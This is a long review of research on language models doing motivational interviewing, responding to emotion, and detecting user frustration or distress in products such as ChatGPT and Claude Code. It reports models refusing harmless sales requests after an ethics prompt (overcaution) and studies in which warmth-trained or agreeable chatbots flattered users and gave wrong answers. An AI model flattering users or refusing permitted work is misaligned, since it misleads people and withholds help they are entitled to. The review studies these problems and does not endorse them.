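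A man who says, "I want to quit, but smoking is my only break," is expressing both a wish to quit and a reason to keep smoking. A counsellor could answer him in at least three ways.

| Reply | Example | What it invites from him |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for change | "Smoking is ruining your lungs. Take a walk instead." | Reasons why a walk won't work |
| Simple reflection | "Smoking is the only break you get." | More about his working day, and perhaps more in favour of smoking |
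| Double-sided reflection | "Smoking is your only break, and you also want to quit." | Reasons why he wants to quit |

Arguing tends to backfire because the smoker already knows the case for quitting. Once the counsellor has made it, he is left to argue for smoking. He may explain that nobody at work minds when smokers step outside, or that he tried walking last year and hated it. He is likely to find these reasons to smoke convincing because he thought of them himself. He may also resent being told what to do and defend smoking to show that the decision is his.

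A simple reflection avoids the argument and shows that the counsellor was listening, but the one in the table reflects only half of what the client said. The double-sided reflection includes both halves, joined with "and" because "but" would seem to cancel the first. It ends on the wish to quit because people tend to respond to the last thing they hear. A system that reduced the client's sentence to a single label such as "resistant" would have no basis for such a reply.

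MI favours change over the status quo. The rating scale that *MIThinker* (2026) reproduces gives top marks to a counsellor who consistently tries to weaken the client's arguments for the status quo. With a client who smokes, the counsellor acknowledges the break that smoking provides and then steers towards quitting. The justification is that the client came for help with smoking and partly wants to stop.

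### Skill in single replies

Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, compared the motivational interviewing skills of ten LLMs with those of an addiction psychiatrist. They used the standard manual for scoring motivational interviewing sessions, which includes ratings from 1 to 5 for a counsellor's technique and for how the counsellor relates to the client. It also includes the number of reflections per question and the share of reflections that are complex, meaning that they add something to what the client said.

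The hardest comparison used 34 recorded sessions with patients at an addiction clinic in Bengaluru. Each of the three best models wrote a reply wherever the psychiatrist had spoken, based on the conversation so far. About 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The models made at least 2.8 reflections per question, and the psychiatrist made 1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 sessions and the psychiatrist on seven.

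In one session, a patient remembered finding his father drunk in the morning and putting him to bed. He felt like punching him, but this was his father. The psychiatrist asked whether he hadn't felt good about it. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, described mixed feelings of anger, frustration and responsibility, which summarized what the patient had said better than the psychiatrist's question did. A little later, the patient mentioned that he didn't smoke or drink until he graduated because he was more into sports. The psychiatrist said "Okay", while Gemini told him that he had made a very conscious choice to go in a different direction from his father.

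Gemini's reply counts as a complex reflection, whereas "Okay" gets no credit. Jha and colleagues admit that this may distort the comparison, since a plain "yeah" is sometimes more helpful. The psychiatrist's median turn was seven words long, and the models' medians were between 27 and 46. Some patients might tire of having every remark interpreted at that length, but these patients couldn't react to the models because their next lines were already in the transcript. The models also never had to build on their own earlier replies, because at each point they were continuing a conversation that the psychiatrist had conducted.

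In a separate test on 96 scripted conversations, the models' replies sounded human enough that two psychiatrists could not reliably tell them from a human expert's. The psychiatrists were right 56% of the time, while always guessing "AI" would have been right for two-thirds of the conversations.

An older study, *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), reported that 38% of GPT-4's responses were high quality without special instructions and 47% with them, compared with 53% for human therapists. The instructions reduced advice that the client hadn't asked for. The gap between prompted GPT-4 and the therapists was still statistically significant, so the title's claim needs caution.

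The measure itself is doubtful. A classifier predicted the quality of GPT-4's responses from features of the text, including commas and apostrophes, and no users rated them, although Huang and colleagues call the measure "user-perceived quality". The improved instructions included using apostrophes sparingly, because the classifier associated them with poor counselling. The human figure of 53% came from a collection of demonstration videos that includes examples of unhelpful counselling, so it partly reflects how many bad examples the collection contains.

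*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) looks at the hardest moment in MI, when a client argues against changing. A counsellor can fail by confronting the client, for example by lecturing the smoker about his lungs, or by giving in, for example by agreeing that this isn't a good year to quit. A good reply accepts his point about needing a break and keeps the subject of quitting open.

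The three small open models in this study confronted the client in 24% to 60% of their replies and gave in to him in no more than 8.5%, despite chatbots' reputation for agreeing with users. Chen and colleagues then trained the models to avoid confrontation. Two of the three became better at respecting the client's position, but all three became worse at keeping the conversation on the change he was considering. Changing only a model's instructions made it more respectful without this drawback.

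Jha and colleagues used larger models and refined a detailed prompt before the test, which may help explain why none of their ten models was confrontational in the scripted conversations. Someone who tells a general chatbot that smoking is his only break hasn't written such a prompt, so he may get a lecture.

### Skill over a whole conversation

A good reply to one line doesn't guarantee a good conversation, because each reply affects what the client says next. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors playing clients. It scored 2.5 for technique and 2.7 for relating to the client, below the manual's thresholds for fair competence (3 and 3.5). The longer format may have been harder, but the low scores can't be attributed to it alone, because GPT-4o was also an older model with a simple prompt.

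Actors and patients are expensive, so researchers increasingly use LLMs to play the client. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, found that these simulated clients can be far too easy to persuade. They based 83 simulated smokers on people who had talked to a counselling chatbot, and had each smoker talk to three LLM counsellors. One was deliberately pushy and confrontational, one followed the principles of motivational interviewing, and one followed those principles and also adapted its strategy to the stage of the conversation. Even the confrontational counsellor got 89% of the ordinary simulated smokers to commit to a next step.

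The researchers therefore built a more guarded client. It reveals its motives one at a time and only when asked, and it won't discuss next steps until it has voiced both sides of its ambivalence and change talk outweighs sustain talk. If the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment too early, it ends the conversation. The confrontational counsellor never got a commitment from this client, while the MI counsellor got one in 23% of conversations and the stage-aware counsellor in 99%.

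The standard MI ratings would not have predicted such a gap. The MI counsellor averaged 3.8 out of 5 with the guarded clients, compared with 4.4 for the stage-aware one, but with the easier clients the MI counsellor scored higher. This suggests that a counsellor can reflect well at every turn and still fail to move the conversation on.

However, these results partly follow from how Zhu and colleagues set up the test. They programmed the client to refuse when a counsellor breaks MI principles, so the test assumed that confrontation would fail. The stage-aware counsellor also received the same signals that controlled the client, including its current stage, which no counsellor of real smokers has. The simulated clients invented facts in 47% of their turns, while the real smokers introduced ungrounded facts in 7% of theirs. The study is more useful as a warning against easy simulated clients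 than as evidence that a counsellor can reach 99%.

None of these tests goes beyond a single conversation. A man trying to quit smoking may commit on Monday, relapse on Thursday and be too ashamed to mention it the following week. A counsellor who sees him regularly has to remember what he said, notice what he has stopped talking about and start again without blaming him. High scores on single replies are weak evidence of whether a model could do this, and it is even harder to judge whether doing it would amount to relating to him.

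### Using the same skill to sell

In 2016, a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer to help it motivate people to buy. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing, responded that the method exists for the client's wellbeing and that using it to sell products is unethical. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (Kong and Moon, 2025) tested whether language models would follow that rule.

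Researchers asked five models to use motivational interviewing to sell ten products, wording the request three ways for each product. Every model helped every time with diamonds, water, phones, books and clothes. For alcohol and tobacco products, GPT-4 refused all 15 requests, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each helped once, and the two Llama models helped four and seven times. Some replies included sample scripts, such as one in which the seller asks a customer hesitating over the price of a phone what is holding him back.

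GPT-4o scored 95% on a multiple-choice quiz about MI, so ignorance of the method doesn't explain this. When Kong and Moon told it to think first about the purpose and ethical use of MI, it refused 10 of the 15 requests for harmless products, but the smallest Llama model still refused none. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. It is also debatable whether models should refuse. Good salespeople listen to their customers' doubts, and listening does little harm if the customer needs a phone and can afford it.

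The risk is greater when the customer doesn't know what the technique is for. Suppose an airline's chatbot detects that a passenger is torn about paying for a better seat. It could reply, "You want to keep the cost down, and you also want to arrive rested." This reply has the same form as the one to the smoker and ends with the side the airline prefers. The passenger may well then talk herself into the purchase. The reply could score highly on a standard MI rating, which measures how skilfully the counsellor encourages change, not who benefits from it.

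## Experiments on people who receive emotional responses from machines

Expert judges can rate a reply highly even if it doesn't help the person who receives it. To measure its effect, researchers have to give the reply to some people, give others something else, and compare the two groups.

### A computer that apologised

One of the first experiments of this kind was *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999). Seventy people tested what they thought was a new web game, with a chance to win $100. Each steered a character through a maze for five minutes, collecting treasure. For half of them, the character kept freezing, as if the network were slow, while the timer kept running.

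The computer then asked each player questions. One group got neutral ones, which gave them no chance to mention the delays. A second group could report the delays, rate their frustration and describe their reaction, but the computer did nothing with the answers. The third group also rated their frustration, from 0 to 10, and a program responded to the rating. If a player chose 8, the program said it sounded as if she had felt terribly frustrated and asked, "Is that about right?" If she said no, the program apologised and let her correct it. If she said yes, it told her that this must feel lousy and apologised "for its part in giving you a crummy experience".

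Everyone then played a deliberately dull game again, with no delays and no prize. They had to play for three minutes and could go on for up to 20. *Computer Response to User Frustration* (1998), Klein's master's thesis, reports that among players who had earlier faced delays, those who got the sympathetic program played for 967 seconds on average, compared with 698 and 540 in the other two groups. Across all 70 players, the program's advantage works out to about 0.8 standard deviations over the neutral questions and 1.2 over the chance to vent, both large effects. Players who could vent did no better than those who were asked neutral questions.

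Klein and colleagues interpret the extra playing time as a sign of relief. They may be right, but players who had suffered no delays also played longer after the sympathetic program, and they had less to be relieved about. The program may simply have made people more obliging. Players who used it reported no more satisfaction at the end than the others did. Each of the six conditions also had only 11 or 12 people, and the assignment wasn't fully random, because the two venting conditions ran first, according to the thesis.

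The result is attractive to companies whatever the explanation, because people went back to the product that had annoyed them and stayed longer. In a longer paper on the experiment, Klein and colleagues discuss how someone could misuse the approach. An airline could apologise skilfully for a bad chatbot without improving it.

Twenty minutes is also a short time. In a later trial by Bickmore and Picard, people spent a month with Laura, an on-screen exercise adviser. Two versions of Laura used the same exercise scripts, but one also asked about users' feelings and responded to them, made small talk and changed its language over time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handling frustration, Relational and Caring computers, Empathy*, a set of slides from Picard's course, reports that users of this more sociable version agreed more strongly that they and Laura trusted each other and that Laura cared about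 them. They were also keener to keep working with Laura. The warmth evidently lasted the month. But the listed effects all concern how people felt about Laura, not how much they exercised, and the sociable version had too many other extra features to show what its responses to feelings contributed.

### Tutors that respond to frustration and confusion

Teaching experiments offer a better measure than playing time, because they can test whether students learned more. Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser compared two versions of AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. The first responded to what students understood. The second also monitored their dialogue, posture and face for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration, and offered encouragement when it detected them. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the second version, but students who already knew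 a lot did not.

One plausible reason is that confusion means different things in the two groups. A confused beginner may be about to give up, while a stronger student may still be working the problem out, and encouragement would only interrupt her. DeFalco, Rowe and colleagues also cite evidence in *Detecting and Addressing Frustration in a Serious Game for Military Training* that emotional feedback has to fit the context to improve learning.

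The AutoTutor comparison doesn't show whether detecting emotions mattered. A tutor that encouraged every beginner at regular intervals, without a camera, might have done as well. Burleson and Picard's *Emotionally Intelligent Learning Companions* describes a design that could separate the effect of detection from the effect of encouragement. Seventy-six children aged 11 to 13 worked on a hard problem with an on-screen companion. For some, the companion used sensors to mirror the child's movements, while for others it played prerecorded movements. Separately, some children got emotional support and others got help with the task. The first comparison isolates the value of sensing the child's state. The second tests emotional support against practical help, which is a more demanding comparison than testing it against no response.

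### People who are undecided about their diet

In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) tested how motivational interviewing affected people who were actually ambivalent. They recruited 26 adults who had at least two worries about their diet, such as too much sugar or too few vegetables. All intended to change within six months, but none planned to do so within a month. The paper's description of the sample covers 24 of them.

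Each person had two conversations of about ten minutes, each on a different worry, in varying order. One was with a standard version of Llama 3, a small open model, and the other was with CounselLLM, the same model with instructions and examples based on motivational interviewing. Before and after each conversation, participants spoke for two minutes about what they knew of the topic, rated the risks of their diet, the benefits of changing it and the barriers to changing it, and said, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely they were to change immediately.

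| Measure | Result, CounselLLM against standard Llama 3 |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | No significant difference |
| Perceived risks, benefits and barriers | No significant difference |
| Intention to change immediately | Rose after both, and significantly more after CounselLLM (generalised η² = 0.064) |

The last figure means that the difference between the two chatbots' effects accounts for about 6% of the variation in intention ratings, a modest to moderate amount. The pattern makes sense because these people already knew that they ate too much sugar, and more information could add little. The knowledge measure was crude, though. It counted ideas per word, so replacing a wrong idea with a right one would not have changed someone's score.

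What people said during the conversations changed too. In the last third of the conversations with the standard model, participants made 20 statements against changing. With CounselLLM they made none, and they made 19 commitments to change. One participant said it was uncomfortable when the chatbot asked how her sugar habit fitted the kind of person she wanted to be, but that the question pushed her to take it more seriously. CounselLLM is thus designed to sometimes turn potential ambivalence into felt ambivalence. This participant was glad of it, but she had volunteered for a study on changing her diet.

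The comparison has weaknesses. Participants complained that the standard model wrote long paragraphs and asked too few questions, so a chatbot that simply wrote less and asked more might have matched CounselLLM. The researchers had explained the study's aims and watched the chats through a shared screen, which may have encouraged people to say they would change. They measured intentions minutes after the chat and never checked what anyone ate. CounselLLM also did not have to detect ambivalence, because the researchers had already used recruitment questions to identify ambivalent people.

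### Feeling heard, until the label

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave people replies written by an AI or a person and labelled each reply as coming from one or the other, sometimes falsely. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, even if the words were identical.

Honest labelling roughly cancels the machine's advantage. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) summarises what appears to be this study and reports that people felt equally heard by an AI labelled as an AI and by a human labelled as a human. An airline that gave the machine a human name would get somewhat higher ratings, but it would be deceiving its customers.

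Rubin and colleagues also reported the label effect in 2025, after nine studies with more than 6,000 people. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a similar study, in which every reply came from an AI but the researchers randomly labelled some as human. People rated the "human" replies as more empathetic, but rated them lower the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them. That suspicion is now reasonable about almost any written message, so written sympathy from humans may be losing some of its value too.

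In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated advice with the AI label as less empathetic than advice with the human label by 0.27 standard deviations, which is a small difference. The label for a human working with an AI lowered empathy ratings by about as much (0.26). The AI label also lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28. These results could mean that people want someone who really cares, but they would also fit a general distrust of AI that has little to do with feelings.

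A machine's lack of feelings can also be an advantage. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies of support after small hurts, such as a rude remark, with 3,341 employed adults in the United States. In the first three, people who got support from an AI, or believed they did, were less afraid of being judged than those who got it from a person, which improved their reported well-being. In the other three, people expected little empathy from an AI and found its support more effective because its replies exceeded those expectations.

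These findings don't contradict the label effect. Someone may rate a machine as less empathetic than a person and still feel better after talking to it, because she didn't have to worry about being judged. Raveendhran and Foulk measured everything by self-report right after the conversation, and they warn that expectations may change as people get used to AI. Sympathy from a chatbot won't exceed expectations if every chatbot offers it.

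Their first result is relevant to masking because fear of being judged is one reason people hide their feelings. They may hide less from a machine, which would then have less to infer. That advantage would shrink if users learned that a company was recording guesses about their moods. People also may not seek out machines for comfort, since participants in the study of people's preferences chose human empathy over AI empathy even though they rated the AI's more highly.

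### Warmth and wrong answers

People like warm replies, so developers have a reason to train models to produce them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) examined how this training affects the answers. They experimented on models, so their results show what people would be told but not how the answers would affect them.

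The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then asked both the original and the warmer versions questions with definite answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They also added statements from the user to the questions, such as that she was feeling down about everything or that she thought the Earth was flat.

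| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. The abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher, but the average increase was 7.4 points. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points). The gap between warm and original models widened when users were sad, but not significantly when they were angry or happy. This matters because users may be least inclined to check a model's answers when they are sad.

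Training can damage a model whatever the tone of the data, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth seemed to have caused the warm models' additional errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

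In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, arguing that the training data caused the drop in accuracy. They collected nearly ten times as many conversations from the same source and trained three models on them, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. On the three sets of factual questions that both teams used, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss.

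The two controls support opposite conclusions, and differences in method may explain why. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models, with 32 billion parameters or more, while at least two of Shi and colleagues' models had 8 billion. The original ChatGPT replies may also have been poor training data for newer models. A general loss of ability doesn't easily explain the result for sadness, though, because any extra sentence, including a happy or angry one, should then have caused more errors in the warm models.

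Shi and colleagues also report evidence against the claim in their title. In a second experiment, they built 4,803 examples to match the tasks in their tests and trained two versions of each model. One was trained to be warm throughout, and the other to vary its tone with the subject: direct for mathematics, firm when the user pressed for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. They then measured honesty on 125 items that check whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states elsewhere. The versions trained to be warm throughout scored 7 to 29 points lower than those with the varied tone. With so few items, the smallest gap could be due to chance, but the largest could not. Both versions were trained on the same user messages, so the difference must come from the replies.

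Careless training probably harms accuracy, and uniform warmth can do further harm when a user wants agreement. Matching the tone to the task is a promising remedy, but it works less well when someone who is miserable asks whether a lump is dangerous, because the reply needs to be both warm and medically precise.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in *Science*, which found that chatbots were on average 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's point of view. After an agreeable chatbot advised them on a personal conflict, participants were less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right. They still preferred the agreeable chatbots, even when the advice was bad. These results weaken studies that measure success by how heard or supported people feel, because a reply can raise those ratings and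 leave the recipient worse off.

### Naming a feeling the person did not state

In nearly all of these experiments, people had already revealed the feeling that the machine responded to. Klein and colleagues' players had rated their frustration a moment earlier. Bak and colleagues chose people who said they were undecided. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote the sadness into the message. The main exception is the tutoring experiments, in which researchers measured learning, not how students felt about having their frustration noticed.

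The results are therefore weak evidence about the airline customer who types "no worries". A player who has just chosen 8 out of 10 has invited a response and is unlikely to be surprised to read that she sounds frustrated, whereas the customer has not stated any feeling. Researchers also cannot estimate the effect on such customers by reducing the benefit of sympathy after a stated feeling to allow for detection errors, because a wrong remark may do harm, not just fail to help.

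After pilot tests, Klein expected some players to reject the program's first description of their frustration, even though it only put their own rating into words. The program therefore let them correct it up to three times, apologising more each time, and finally asked them to describe the feeling themselves. Letting people make corrections is far more important when a system guesses their feelings from indirect signs.

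The closest experiments on wrong guesses about emotions tested remarks made by people, not machines. In six studies published in 2021, Alisa Yu, Justin Berg and Julian Zlatev found that people trusted someone more who remarked on their feelings, for instance by saying "You seem upset". Mistaking a good mood for a bad one still earned more trust than saying nothing, but mistaking a bad mood for a good one did not. If this held for chatbots, wrongly guessing that a customer is annoyed would do little harm. It may not hold, because the researchers attribute the trust to the time and effort the speaker risks. A colleague who mentions that you seem upset may have to spend the next half hour listening, while customers know that a chatbot takes no such risk.

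Evidence suggests that one poor reply from a chatbot can lower a user's opinion of the whole conversation. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations between 109 office workers and language models, and had the workers rate the empathy of each reply. Conversations with a single poor reply received much lower overall ratings. This wasn't an experiment, so a worker who was already dissatisfied may have rated everything lower, and a reply can be poor without misreading a feeling. Reactions also differ from person to person. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a small study of a chatbot for stress, one participant called the "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another found the message kind despite knowing it was automated.

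A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing evidence. Let p be the share of a system's guesses that are right, h the good that a correct remark does and w the harm that a wrong one does. Mentioning the feeling helps on balance only if

h/w > (1 − p)/p

The illustrative detector of frustrated voices was right about one time in three, so a correct remark would have to do twice as much good as a wrong one does harm. If the airline used the detector only after three wrong answers, about 69% of its guesses would be right, and a correct remark would have to do a little under half as much good as a wrong one does harm. But if a customer was deliberately hiding her annoyance, even a correct remark may do harm (h may be negative), and then no level of accuracy would justify it.

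An airline could measure h and w fairly easily. After three wrong answers, it would randomly assign each customer to one of four replies: a correction alone, a correction and an apology, both of these plus a remark that the customer seems frustrated, or both plus a question about how she is finding the chat. Afterwards, an independent researcher would privately ask each customer how annoyed she had been before the reply, how she felt after it and whether she had wanted anyone to notice. The second group matters most, because without it the researcher could mistake the effect of the apology for the effect of the remark about her feelings.

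## Products in use and what their users say

Companies already scan people's messages to AI systems for signs of emotion, mainly to find out whether a product annoys its users and to spot users who may be in danger. Neither purpose requires the system to report what it has inferred to anyone.

### A list of swear words

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its assistant for programmers, by shipping a file containing the full readable code along with the program (Kim, 2026, *The Claude Code Source Leak*). Developers found a fixed list of swear words, insults and complaints in the code, including "so frustrating" and "this sucks". According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the program checks users' messages against this list and appears to record a match as negative feeling. The check is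 simple text matching, which costs almost nothing to run.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed the practice on social media. Tangermann, in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*, quotes him calling it "one of the signals" his team uses to tell whether people are having a good experience. The team plots it on a dashboard. Two outside developers who read the code, Rahat Chowdhury and Alex Kim, say a match doesn't change Claude's replies. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. Chowdhury and Kim are probably right about the program they read, but they couldn't tell from its code what the company does with the records afterwards.

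Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, is more worried about how companies might later use a signal than about the matching. A company may collect it for one purpose and then use it elsewhere in the product, in ways users neither expect nor agree to. She points out that older internet platforms used small behavioural cues to decide what people saw and how to categorise them.

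A list like this finds only open frustration. The airline customer's "No worries, I'll sort it out myself" would match nothing on it. The appointment-booking company in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' study searched for similar words and found 1% of its frustrated conversations. Programmers may swear more than people booking appointments, so Claude Code's list may do better. The list can also raise false alarms, such as when a programmer writes "this sucks" about her own old code.

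A detector that misses most frustrated people can still be useful for comparing one release with the next. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 sessions frustrate the user and 5% of frustrated users swear, so the dashboard shows 50 matches. If a bad release raises the number of frustrating sessions to 1,500, matches rise to 75, and the team learns that something went wrong. The comparison fails if people's habits change. If the tool spreads to offices where managers can read the logs, and only 2% of frustrated users there swear, 1,500 frustrating sessions produce 30 matches and the product would seem to have improved.

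### Satisfaction estimated from ordinary messages

A language model can rate the sentiment of messages that contain no swear words. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) tried this in *Reading Between the Lines*, using messages to Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's own developers. They randomly sampled 372 users who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. A model rated every message after the first in each conversation from extremely negative to extremely positive, on the assumption that each message reacts to the reply before it. At first, the model often mistook pasted error messages for bad temper, so the researchers added a step to separate the developer's own words from the error log.

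About 7% of all the developers' messages were rated negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral. The rest were opening messages, sent before there was a reply to react to. Developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on only 0.6% of turns, so positive or negative ratings were about 13 times as common as button presses.

To check the ratings, two of the researchers labelled a sample of 50 messages from each category. The model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases, and in 85% of negative ones. Nobody asked the developers what they had felt. Some had pressed a thumbs button, but only 32 messages had both a button press and a non-neutral rating. The two measures tended to agree on those messages.

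The 75% is therefore mostly evidence that the model labels text roughly as another reader would. Messages that mask annoyance would probably be labelled neutral. If one in ten neutral messages came from an annoyed developer who typed a plain instruction, those would make up 7.5% of all messages, about as many as the model labelled negative.

Developers with lower average ratings in the first four weeks of the comparison were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so the ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who came back. Conversations with negative ratings lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. A long conversation might therefore be a sign of trouble that the user doesn't mention, though hard tasks also take longer.

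Nam and colleagues suggest several uses for the ratings, including choosing conversations to train future models on. Bogen describes this kind of move. A developer's annoyance might not change the reply she gets but still affect how the next model answers everyone. This may well be good, since a company that learns from its failures should annoy fewer people. But users who know only that the company measures their satisfaction have not been told that the ratings might also shape future models.

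*TRACE*, by Amazon researchers Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), describes a system that relies more on what people do. It looks for users who correct an AI agent, rephrase a request or give up, as well as for negative wording. It then goes back through the agent's steps to find the source of the error, and proposes a change to the agent's instructions or documents for a person to review. In the airline chat, the repeated explanations and the customer's departure would count as evidence of failure, which the system might trace to an outdated page about name changes.

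This approach suits the airline chat because it fixes the cause of the complaint without deciding whether the customer was furious or mildly annoyed. In tests on 60 synthetic conversations with planted faults, the system found the faulty step 73% of the time, and 82% of its fixes worked. Zhao and colleagues developed it on a company's private system but could not publish those data, so its error rate with real users is unknown. When a user leaves a chat, it can be hard to tell whether she got what she needed or gave up.

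### Distress in ChatGPT

Detecting distress is a different problem, because these states are much rarer and missing one can lead to someone's death. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often three kinds of warning sign appear in ChatGPT conversations.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
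| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two user rates into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The suicide figure for users covers only people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs. The 1.2 million therefore excludes anyone who only hints at suicide.

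OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms to find a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't report precision or recall. Even a small error can distort such low rates. If a system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand and missed nobody, a true rate of 0.05% would look like 0.15%. If it missed people who hide their distress, the true rate could be higher than the estimate. OpenAI calls the figures its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially.

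The company reports an agreement rate of 71–77%, which is how often clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable, not how accurate the detector is. The same clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, so the replies had probably improved, whatever the detector's accuracy.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) comes closer to addressing hidden feelings. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice "subtle or evolving cues", so that it can respond differently to an ordinary-looking request after earlier signs of despair. In rare, serious cases, another model also writes short "safety summaries" of conversations, which ChatGPT can use in later ones for a limited time.

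Safe replies rose by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's own evaluations. Some probably contain mistakes, which could carry over into a user's next chat. The test conversations included warning signs by design, so the results don't show how ChatGPT handles people who give almost none.

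Detection can also lead to action beyond the reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the company's 2025 policy. When its systems detected someone planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversation. The team could ban the account and, if the threat was imminent and serious, refer the case to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

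The right threshold depends on what the system does with a flag. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the people at risk, wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, and looks for a state that affects 0.15% of users. About 12% of its flags would be right, so acting on them would help on balance only if a correct response did more than seven times as much good as a mistaken one did harm. Offering a helpline number could easily meet that standard, since a person who doesn't need it loses a few seconds. Sending the police would be harder to justify. So would telling customers that they seem frustrated, because that does little good even when the guess is right.

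### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes its rules for everyday conversation in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which asks models to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Care is one of its five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. By that definition, correcting the name on a traveller's ticket matters at least as much as sounding concerned about their delay.

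The Spec also limits how far a model should go in inferring what users leave unsaid. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be replacing the person's judgement with its own. In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Likewise, the airline's chatbot could offer a human agent, but it shouldn't transfer the customer on the assumption that she is too polite to ask.

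According to Mowshowitz, other guidance in the Spec encourages models to use what they know about a user to adjust their replies, silently or in a natural way where possible, without overriding the request. A model that adjusts silently is also deciding what someone wants without telling them. The two pieces of guidance are compatible only if the adjustments are small. A customer who wasn't annoyed loses nothing if a chatbot drops its cheerful tone, but if it leaves out bad news because she seems upset, she misses information she needed and may never find out.

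Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case because the anger is in the text. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which he says puts more emphasis on character and virtue. If he is right, a transcript would be easier to check against OpenAI's guidance, while Anthropic's would leave more to Claude's judgement when a customer writes "no worries". Both documents set out aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

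### What chatbot users want

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people in the United States about empathy from chatbots. They used Prolific in summer 2025 to recruit only people who had already felt that a chatbot was empathetic. All 21 had used one for therapy or companionship. The interviewees can explain what such users value and dislike, but they don't represent the public or customers who only want to correct a ticket.

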